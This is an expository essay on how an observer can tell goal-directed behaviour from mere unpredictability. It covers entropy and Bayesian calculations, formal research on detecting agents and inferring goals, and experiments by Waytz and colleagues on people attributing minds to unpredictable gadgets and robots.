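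In another post of the same year, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagined a randomised Kasparov. An observer writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move in each position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, the observer is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. But the computer would play much worse, because it would sometimes pick a terrible move that the observer had given a small probability. If one move in fifty is a blunder, a game of forty moves has about a 55% chance of containing at least one, and a single blunder can lose a game against a grandmaster. So two players can be equally unpredictable from move to move even though only one of them reliably wins.

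One reader objected that the observer had described the computer unfairly, because an observer who is sure that Kasparov would never make a certain move should give it a probability of zero, and then the computer would never make it either. This is correct, but a weak player can rarely be so sure. He has to leave some probability on moves that Kasparov would reject at a glance, because he can't tell them from brilliant ones.

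Yudkowsky also wrote that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A commenter replied that an opponent who moves at random produces a similar effect. Nobody can predict the opponent's moves, but any competent player can predict winning, and becomes more confident with each surprisingly bad move.

The reply shows why the word "superior" matters. A baffling move suggests a deep plan only if the observer already has reason to think the player is strong, such as a record of winning. The same move by a stranger is more likely to be a mistake.

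The random player's predictable loss depends on his opponent, so it doesn't show that he has the goal of losing. If he plays another random mover, neither is the likely loser. A player who was trying to lose would still manage it, if only by resigning. Kasparov beats almost everyone, whatever their style. An observer can therefore test whose goal a result reflects by changing the other participants and seeing whether the result stays the same.

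### Measuring the uncertainty

Entropy makes the contrast between means and results precise. If an observer gives the possible outcomes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For n equally likely outcomes, entropy is log₂ n. A system that is nearly always predictable can still produce a very surprising outcome. The car that starts on 99% of mornings has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, but a failure to start carries about 6.6 bits of surprise.

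Suppose a driver takes one of eight equally likely routes to the same address. For a passenger who knows the address but not the route, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits over routes and 0 bits over destinations.

Compare a walker who takes three steps along a line, tossing a coin before each to decide between left and right. There are eight possible paths, each with probability 1/8, so the entropy over paths is again 3 bits. The walker can finish three steps to the left, one to the left, one to the right or three to the right. Only one path leads to each of the far points, but three lead to each of the near ones, so the probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The entropy over end points is

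2 × (1/8) × log₂ 8 + 2 × (3/8) × log₂(8/3) ≈ 0.75 + 1.06 = 1.81 bits

A clockwork toy that always makes the same run has an entropy of zero for both.

| System | Entropy over paths | Entropy over results |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with eight routes to one address | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Walker who tosses a coin for each of three steps | 3 bits | about 1.81 bits |
| Clockwork toy | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An observer has to look at both the paths and the results to tell the driver from the walker and the toy, because the driver's paths look like the walker's and its results look like the toy's.

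These figures depend on what the observer knows as well as on what the system does. The driver has already chosen a route and is certain of it. The paper machine's next move has zero entropy for B, who has the program, but may have several bits of entropy for C.

The figures also depend on how the observer groups the results. Even the walker's paths converge a little, because the same steps taken in a different order end at the same point. If the observer records only whether the walker finishes within three steps of the start, the entropy over results falls to zero, though the walker isn't aiming at anything. Nearly any behaviour has a predictable result if the observer describes it loosely enough. The driver's arrival is stronger evidence of a goal because a car that turned at random would probably end up somewhere else. Working out how much stronger requires a separate calculation that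 compares probabilities.

How predictable an agent's results are also depends on its ability and its opposition. When two equally strong chess players meet, an observer cannot predict the moves or the winner, even though both players want to win.

### A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl

Someone releases a ball from one of eight equally likely points on the rim of a bowl. For an observer who doesn't know which point, the ball's path has 3 bits of entropy and its final resting place has 0, the same figures as for the driver. Like the marble that Bedau used against Nagel, this ball has no goal. Gravity pulls it down the slope, friction uses up its energy, and the bottom is the only place where it can stay at rest. The forces acting on the ball at each moment are enough to explain its movement.

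Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* argued about a pinball, which bounces off so many bumpers that nobody can calculate its path, although everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom. One commenter asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another answered that anyone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom, without thinking about its final position in advance. A weaker chess player who estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each move can predict only how the randomised Kasparov, who picks moves at random with those probabilities, would do. To predict that the real Kasparov will win, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

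That answer holds for observers with ordinary knowledge. Someone who knew exactly how Kasparov would respond to every position could deduce his win one move at a time, as the Martian physicists could. Even then, it would be quicker to predict the win from his goal, whereas giving the ball a goal would not shorten the prediction that it rolls downhill.

Another commenter claimed that we can identify a control system inside a black box just by seeing that its results stay the same while its actions vary. The ball is a counterexample, since it comes to rest in the same place even when its path varies. The observer needs to see how the system responds to obstacles that its usual surroundings don't contain.

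Suppose someone presses a ring of clay into the bowl around its lowest point. A gently released ball rolls down and stops at the ring, an inch from the bottom, although a short climb would let it descend further. Now suppose the police close the main bridge to the airport. The driver may turn round and travel directly away from the airport for ten minutes, accepting this temporary loss because it lets her reach another bridge.

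Going the long way round doesn't by itself prove that something has a goal. Another commenter pointed out that superfluids, such as liquid helium at very low temperatures, can flow uphill before they flow down. The helium forms a thin film that creeps up the wall of an open container, over the rim and down the outside, so the container slowly empties. The film forms because the wall attracts helium atoms, and it coats the wall whether or not there is anywhere lower to go, whereas the driver makes her detour only if she thinks the other bridge will get her to the airport.

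So an observer should also check whether the system uses information, for example by changing the information but not the obstacle. If the radio wrongly reports that the bridge is closed, the driver takes the detour even though the road is clear. No false report could make the ball stop short of the bottom, because only the forces on it matter. A thermostat is an intermediate case. A nearby candle can give it a false reading, but it responds only to the present temperature in one place, while the driver can respond to a bridge she hasn't yet reached.

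Passing both tests is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but a system can pass them without having an intention, as the thermostat does. In its usual surroundings, a system may never face either test. A tram reaches the airport every day from any stop on the line, and when nothing blocks the way, its passengers see no difference between its arrival and the car driver's. If a fallen tree blocks both the road and the track, the driver looks for another route, while the tram stays where it is until someone moves the tree.

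## Calculating whether behaviour is better explained by a goal

How strongly does a car's arrival at the airport suggest that its driver wanted to go there? An observer needs two probabilities to answer this: how likely the arrival was if she had that goal, and how likely it was if the car was turning at random. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines them:

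odds of a goal afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if there is a goal) / P(evidence if there is none)

If drivers with a flight to catch reach the airport 95 times in 100, and a car turning at random would reach it once in 1,000, an arrival multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 950. The change in the odds depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, so an event that is equally improbable on both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged, however surprising it is.

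### Ten steps on a grid

For example, a dot might move over a large grid one square at a time, going north, south, east or west. Twenty places could be its goal, and for each one, exactly one direction from any square counts as the way towards it. One hypothesis is that the dot is an agent with one of the 20 places as its goal, each equally likely. At every step it moves towards that place with probability 0.85 and in each other direction with probability 0.05. The rival hypothesis is that the dot is a device without a goal, which moves in each direction with probability 0.25.

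Suppose that nine of its first ten steps lead towards a well. If the well is the goal, the probability of exactly these ten steps is 0.85⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.0116. For the device, any given sequence of ten steps has a probability of 0.25¹⁰, just under one in a million, so the ratio is about 12,000. But the observer picked out the well only after seeing the steps, and under the agent hypothesis, the well had only one chance in 20 of being the goal. Dividing by 20 leaves a factor of about 600 in favour of the agent. Any other place that fits the steps would raise this a little.

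If no more than three of the ten steps lead towards any one place, the probability of the steps is at most 0.85³ × 0.05⁷, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, even for the best-fitting goal. The average over all 20 goals can't be higher than that, so the odds shift towards the device by a factor of at least about 2,000. The unpredictability of these steps counts against a goal, because an agent of this kind would hardly ever wander so much.

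An agent can still be unpredictable at first. If five of the places lie in each direction, the agent hypothesis gives every direction a probability of 0.25 for the first step, as the device hypothesis does, so that step doesn't favour either hypothesis. The evidence comes from later steps that agree with earlier ones. With seven of ten steps towards the well, the factor is only about 2.

The observer's confidence should also depend on how common he thought agents were beforehand. If he thought one dot in a thousand was an agent, the factor of 600 raises the probability that this dot is one to about 38%, so the device is still the more likely explanation.

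### A device that follows a script

Something without a goal need not move randomly. A clockwork toy, for example, may run in a straight line. Suppose the dot takes ten steps due east, towards the only one of the 20 places in that direction. These steps are about 10,000 times more probable if the dot is an agent than if it is a random device. But if the observer also considers a toy that always goes straight, in one of four equally likely directions, the probability of ten steps east is 1/4 for the toy and 0.85¹⁰ / 20, or about 0.01, for the agent. The steps are therefore about 25 times more probable for the toy than for the agent.

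More elaborate scripts take longer to detect. About a million different lists of ten moves are possible, and an observer who considers them all equally likely should think a given list no more likely to come from a script than from the random device. The run in which nine steps led towards the well therefore favours the agent over the script by the same factor of 600.

Somebody then puts the dot back at its starting point, and it makes the same ten moves again, including the one stray step. A script was certain to repeat them, but an agent heading for the well had only a 0.0116 chance of doing so, so the odds in favour of the agent over the script fall to about 7 to 1. After a third identical run, the odds favour the script by about 12 to 1. The random device is no longer a plausible explanation, since it had less than one chance in a million of matching the moves each time.

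Moving the starting point is a quicker test. If the dot begins on the far side of the well, an agent will turn round, while a script will make its usual moves and end up farther from it. Dennett's example of the mouse and the bar relies on the same kind of test.

If the wandering dot also repeats its ten aimless steps exactly, the evidence favours the script over the random device by about a million to one. An observer who had called the first run random would have been wrong, though right that it showed no sign of a goal.

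### Working back from a route to a goal

The grid example assumes the probability of each step. In a place with walls and detours, the observer has to work out these probabilities from a model of how someone with a given goal would plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this inverse planning. A computer calculates how a roughly rational agent would act for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed actions. Each step carries a penalty until the agent arrives, so the best plan is the shortest route. The agent moves at random when a parameter, β, is zero, and almost always picks the best step when β is high.

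Baker and his co-authors tested whether people reason in a similar way. Sixteen participants watched a small circle move around a wall in a simple maze with three lettered goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B but not to goal A. When the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants took the unused short cut into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the circle's latest steps fitted both equally well.

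The model that best matched these ratings allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal, which had to treat every change of direction as a mistake, but 0.96 for a rule of thumb that looked only at the circle's last move. In a second experiment, participants judged what the goal had been at earlier points on a completed path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the rule of thumb. Most of these animations therefore gave little evidence of whether people were reasoning about plans or just noticing which way the circle was heading.

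The third experiment distinguished the two models more clearly. Twenty-three participants saw complete paths and predicted which way the circle would go from a new starting point. If it had made the same detour from several starting points, they expected it to pass through the same square again. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for one stop on the way, and at 0.54 with those of a version of the last-move rule adapted to this task.

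Baker and colleagues use the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter. An observer who can invent any errand can explain any path perfectly, so their model gives goals with extra stops a lower prior probability. One small detour is then best explained as noise, but if she makes the same detour every day, an errand becomes the better explanation.

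The experimenters told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens. Neither the people nor the models had to decide whether a circle had a goal at all.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as a device or as an agent. They define a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a function that it tries to maximise. They start with equal odds on the two hypotheses, average over many possible devices and agents, and update the odds as the system moves.

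The test case was a triangle moving in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ (more than 10¹⁴) different strict rules. Some devices could also break their rules occasionally. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a best step towards it except when it made an error.

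When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it ran straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured an agent by about 900 to one. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 were enough, favoured an agent more strongly, by about 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to get there even by a poor route.

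The result could depend on which agents the method included. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. A device explained this path better than an agent did if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but an agent explained it far better once the method included agents that occasionally changed goals.

After 100 random steps, the method assigned a probability of 0.92 to a device and 0.08 to an agent. In the grid example, 100 random steps would practically rule out an agent. The results differ because the dot's error rate was fixed at 15%, while Orseau and colleagues averaged over all error rates. With four directions, an agent that errs three times in four can be indistinguishable from a random device. Wandering is therefore weaker evidence against a goal when the observer allows for more error.

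A system without foresight can still count as an agent on this approach. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can select strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and his co-authors point out that describing it as a mechanism would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state.

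### Changing what the actions achieve

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a method which considers only what a system actually does can mistake a lucky fit for a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does as well as it could if its goal were to stop the water. They also object that very simple behaviour, such as a single choice between left and right, already has such a short description that a goal cannot describe it more briefly.

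They define agents instead as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The rock would not change if someone widened the pipe. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to discover this. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It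 will also reverse its choice if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

Further experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm and prove that, under demanding assumptions, it correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. The experimenter must be able to change every relevant mechanism, and each agent must learn of the changes and respond in the best possible way.

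This definition is stricter than the ordinary notion of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat compensates for an open window, but if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and his co-authors say the same of a program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning. The finished program is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in different surroundings would have produced a different program. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

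### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal. For each level of success at that goal, the observer finds the pattern of behaviour that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. He then picks whichever of these patterns, q, best predicts what the system does. If there are n possible actions, the score for one decision is the average value of

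ln q(action) − ln(1/n)

and for a series of decisions he adds up the scores.

In one example, cheese appears on a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is an 80% chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

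A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, also scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result could give such behaviour a negative score.

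The score is closely related to the odds in the grid example. If the observer knows which place is the goal, and each step towards it earns a reward, the agent that steps that way with probability 0.85 scores about 0.80 per step. Since e⁰·⁸⁰ is about 2.2, a typical step roughly doubles the odds that the dot is this agent rather than a random device.

MacDermott and his co-authors tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where wind could push the agent over a cliff. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Its score for reaching the target fell, because an easier target made success weaker evidence of aiming. When the algorithm could search for other goals, the score stayed high, because the agent always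 went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

The score depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the variables are the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the observer can treat doing exactly that as its goal. The measure is therefore of little use for testing whether a language model has the goal of producing the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also reflects only the situations that the system meets, so a fixed script that leads to the cheese can score as well as a real search for it if the cheese is always in the same place.

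*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting systems. The criticism has some force because the score depends on which variables the observer chooses. But two observers who agree on the variables, the surroundings and the candidate goals will calculate the same score. They can also check by experiment whether a goal that predicts well in one setting still does so in another. They still have to choose which goals to consider.

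### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to infer what she wants, because behaviour depends on both her goals and how well she pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this problem by describing a person with a reward function, R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit her policy, π, if p(R) = π.

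For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. For example, a strong chess player might want to win and be good at finding ways to do it. She might want to lose and be so bad at it that she always picks the move that serves her goal worst. She might want nothing and move out of habit. Or she might value each move for its own sake and not care how the game ends. All four explanations predict the same moves in every position, so we can't tell which is right by watching more games.

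It matters which is true, because a friend who thought she wanted to lose might try to help by distracting her at critical moments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that someone who tries to serve a person's goals without assuming anything about her planner can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation won't reliably pick out the believable one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. "She has no goal and simply follows this policy" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is one of the simplest explanations. They argue that a believable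 account of her goals and weaknesses is more complex because it has to specify, for instance, which of her moves were mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so wanting to lose and choosing moves that work against that goal is about as simple as wanting to win and planning well.

These claims depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the believable account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would not be a reasonable language, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

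The result weakens claims about which goal someone has more than it weakens the claim that her behaviour is organised around some outcome. The shortest program that reproduces a strong chess player's moves may well work by searching for checkmate. If so, the account in which she has no goal would still contain that search, described as habit. The account in which she wants to lose also refers to checkmate. Her behaviour can therefore show that checkmate explains her moves, even if it can't show whether she is seeking it or failing to avoid it. MacDermott's measure treats these two cases alike for the same reason.

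Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about goals or planners that observation alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions, and infer that people already share some of them because people often agree about who is being irrational. One such assumption in the grid example is that an agent steps towards its goal 85% of the time, which rules out a dot that wants to avoid the well but keeps walking to it by mistake. Another is Dennett's rule that observers should begin by attributing desires for food, comfort and survival.

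Such assumptions can be wrong. Many models treat people's mistakes as random, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that real mistakes are often systematic. If a man who wants to give up smoking lights a cigarette every evening, a model that allows only for random lapses will, after enough evenings, infer that he wants to smoke. To reach a better answer, it would have to allow for weakness of will, and perhaps use what he says about his wishes.

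Experiments help with part of the problem, since moving the well exposes a script and widening the pipe exposes the rock. But a player who wanted to lose and planned backwards would adapt to a rule change exactly as a player who wanted to win would. Kenton's method avoids this difficulty only by assuming that agents respond in the best way for their goals.

Researchers could also look for goals inside the system. MacDermott and his co-authors suggest that working out the procedure a trained network follows might reveal which variables it aims at, and that the answer might still hold in unfamiliar situations. They measured behaviour instead because, in 2024, they considered this kind of research to be at an early stage. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that definitions based on internal mechanisms also have trouble separating systems that have goals from systems that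 don't. For example, a researcher who found a number inside a chess program that rises as checkmate approaches would still need to show that the program picks its moves because they raise that number. The researcher could test this by altering the number and seeing whether the moves change.

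## What experiments show about unpredictability and the attribution of mind

Whether people think a chess program has a goal depends on the people as well as the program. Psychologists have studied how people attribute goals since the 1940s, though their best-known early result had little to do with surprise.

### Moving shapes and efficient routes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, and many described the large triangle as a bully who fights the small one and chases the disc.

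Heider later said, in a passage that Waytz and colleagues quote, that a viewer who sees only movements faces "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that the film becomes orderly once the viewer attributes motives to the shapes. Attributing motives is compression in Dennett's sense, because "the large triangle is chasing the disc" summarises dozens of turns that the viewer would otherwise have to remember one by one.

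Random movement is harder to predict than a chase, but it seems to suggest a mind less strongly. Waytz and colleagues review several brain-imaging experiments in which people watched animated shapes. Brain areas used to think about other minds were more active when the shapes moved socially or intentionally than when they moved randomly or mechanically. So unpredictable movement isn't enough to make people see a mind, and the students who watched Heider and Simmel's film were responding to how the shapes moved in relation to one another.

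Infants respond to a more specific cue. György Gergely and colleagues, in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. They then removed the block, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A second group had first watched the circle jump when the block was not in its way, so the jump was never necessary. Those infants didn't look longer at the jump than at the straight path.

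The usual interpretation is that infants in the first group saw reaching the large circle as the goal and expected the shortest available route, much as in the model of Baker and colleagues. Looking times can't show whether infants think the circle wants anything, but they do suggest that one-year-olds expect efficient movement and can be surprised *because* they have already attributed a goal. When a computer or a robot surprises people, the surprise may instead come first and lead them to see a mind.

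### Computers, gadgets and robots

Waytz and his co-authors proposed that this happens because of effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The psychologist Robert White introduced the term in 1959. People know more about human minds than about almost anything else, so they may draw on that knowledge to make sense of a puzzling object. If so, people should anthropomorphise more when a thing is unpredictable and when they have more reason to predict it.

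Two earlier experiments had suggested something similar. Barrett and Johnson (2003) let some participants, but not others, control a set of marbles that seemed to move by themselves. The participants without control used more language about intentions when they described the marbles. Waytz and colleagues note that the amount of such language would also rise if those participants simply said more overall. In the other experiment, published by Epley, Waytz and co-workers in 2008, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, and people who strongly desired control gave both dogs higher ratings. But the two dogs may also have differed in other ways.

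The first of the 2010 studies was a pair of surveys about computers. Students marked a line to show how often their computer gave them trouble. One group of 49 also marked how far it appeared to have "a mind of its own", and the correlation between the two marks was 0.52. For another group of 63, the second question was whether the computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, and the correlation was 0.34.

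With so few students, the correlations are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.28 to 0.70 for the first group and about 0.10 to 0.54 for the second. The surveys also can't show that malfunctions caused people to see a mind in their computers. Waytz and his co-authors acknowledge that people whose computers often malfunction may have owned them for a different length of time and may know less about computers. Malfunctions are also unpleasant as well as unexpected, and either feature could have mattered.

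In the second study, the researchers varied predictability themselves. Thirty-two people read about 30 robotic gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Each gadget was described as predictable to one group and unpredictable to another, so differences between gadgets could not explain the result.

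The participants then rated each gadget from 1 to 7 on whether it appeared to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Their instructions were to take the questions literally. The average rating was 2.02 for the unpredictable versions and 1.69 for the predictable ones. The participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they were not just giving them higher marks for everything.

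People may associate unpredictability with humans, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When the researchers asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. When they asked which kind of behaviour in a device would remind people most of a human, 17 chose unpredictable behaviour, 15 chose predictable behaviour and 7 chose neither. However, 39 people are too few to rule out a weak association.

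The third study used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Twenty-three people first learned which gadgets were predictable and had to score 100% on a quiz. Then, in the scanner, they rated from 1 to 5 to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own. They gave the unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58.

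Only one area, centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, was significantly more active when people judged the unpredictable gadgets. People use this region when they think about other people's mental states. Waytz and colleagues had reasoned that if participants were merely perceiving the gadgets as alive, the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the movement of living things, would be more active. If participants were only thinking about unpredictability, other areas should have responded, but the researchers found neither pattern.

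The researchers concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a figure of speech. This inference is uncertain because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has other functions, including processing rewards and noticing failed predictions. The researchers tried to address this by showing that the area's activity rose and fell with activity in several other areas involved in thinking about minds. That makes their interpretation more plausible, but much of the same network is also active when people are resting. Even if participants were thinking about human minds, they may have been using them as a comparison, without believing that the gadget had a mind.

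### A robot that answers at random

In the fourth study, people interacted with something unpredictable instead of reading about it. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers did not depend on the questions. In one condition, the computer answered yes five times and no five times, in random order. It answered yes eight times in a second condition and no eight times in a third.

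Each answer from the half-and-half robot has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with about 0.72 bits for the mostly-yes and mostly-no robots. Visitors rated the half-and-half robot highest on the questions about mind, averaging 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mostly-yes robot averaged 1.57 and the mostly-no robot 1.26.

In the planned comparison, the half-and-half robot differed statistically significantly from the other two combined. When the robots were compared separately, it differed significantly only from the mostly-no robot. Its lead over the mostly-yes robot could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.33), so that comparison alone gives little reason to think that unpredictability mattered.

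The visitors' judgements of predictability didn't follow the entropy either. They rated the mostly-no robot at 3.79 out of 5 for predictability and the mostly-yes robot at 2.88, although their answers had equal entropy. Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may have been the correct answer more often to the questions people asked. Someone who asks a robot whether it eats breakfast expects it to say no, and is surprised if it says yes, however often it has said yes before. Entropy calculated from the answers alone doesn't account for these expectations.

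The less predictable visitors rated a robot on average, the more mind they saw in it. But this comparison covers only three robots, so it is weak evidence. Another explanation is that a robot that says no to nearly everything seems broken, whereas people would expect mixed answers from someone who had listened to the questions.

The researchers asked visitors how well they could understand Asimo's thought process. The answers did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and had almost no correlation (0.04) with how predictable the visitors found the robot. This does not fit easily with the idea that people were trying to make sense of a puzzling robot, but Waytz and his co-authors suggest that visitors may have thought the question was about the software.

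### Paying people to predict

In the studies of gadgets and Asimo, the object's behaviour changed from one condition to another, so people might have been reacting to the behaviour itself. The fifth study kept the behaviour the same and changed only how much people wanted to predict it. Sixty-three people watched six short videos of a robot called R1. Each video stopped before the end, and the screen showed two possible outcomes. For instance, after someone struck R1, it might either strike back or pull away. Half the participants had to choose between the outcomes and knew they would earn a dollar for each correct choice. The rest only read the outcomes.

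Before seeing how the videos ended, all participants rated R1's mind on a scale from 1 to 7. The paid participants gave an average rating of 2.20, and the others 1.65. This difference is the paper's best evidence for effectance motivation, because neither R1's behaviour nor the wording of the outcomes could explain it.

Still, only the paid participants made predictions and had a reason to care about being right. Predicting whether a robot will hit back may lead someone to think about what it intends, even without a dollar at stake. Waytz and colleagues deliberately combined prediction with payment to make sure that people were motivated. A third group that made predictions without payment would have shown how much the money added.

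It is also unclear whether the effect was specific to mind. The paid participants also gave R1 somewhat higher ratings for qualities such as usefulness and strength. That difference was not statistically significant, but payment also did not raise the ratings of mind significantly more than it raised these other ratings. Perhaps people who attend more closely to a robot are more impressed by it in general.

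### Low ratings and an ambiguous question

The ratings in all four experiments were low. The last column of this table shows how far up the scale each average was, from 0% (everybody chose the lowest answer) to 100% (everybody chose the highest).

| Experiment of Waytz and colleagues | Scale | Average ratings of mind | Distance up the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets: unpredictable / predictable (32 people) | 1–7 | 2.02 / 1.69 | 17% / 12% |
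| Gadgets, in the scanner: unpredictable / predictable (23 people) | 1–5 | 2.73 / 1.58 | 43% / 15% |
| Asimo: half-and-half / mostly yes / mostly no (55 people) | 1–5 | 1.87 / 1.57 / 1.26 | 22% / 14% / 7% |
| R1: paid to predict / not paid (63 people) | 1–7 | 2.20 / 1.65 | 20% / 11% |

Most of these averages are closer to a flat denial than to the middle of the scale. An average of 1.87 could mean that most visitors thought Asimo had almost no mind, or that many thought it had none and a few thought it had quite a lot. Four of the 23 people in the scanner gave every gadget the lowest rating, however it was described. The experiments therefore support the modest claim that unpredictability makes people somewhat less inclined to deny that a machine has a mind.

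The size of the effect is also uncertain. The figures that Waytz and colleagues report give a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.05 points for the effect of payment on the ratings of R1. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, an experiment with 63 people would detect it only about six times in ten. A series of small experiments that all succeed is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers are more likely to publish successes, and small experiments that succeed tend to exaggerate the effect.

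The scanner study had by far the largest effect, and it was the only one of the four that asked a single question, about "a mind of its own". English speakers often use this phrase for things that are hard to control. They say a shopping trolley has a mind of its own when a wheel sticks, without meaning that it thinks. Participants who agreed that an unpredictable gadget had a mind of its own may have been restating that it was unpredictable. The other three experiments averaged this question with others on topics such as consciousness and intentions, and their effects were smaller. Two of them also asked about free will, which is closely associated with unpredictability too.

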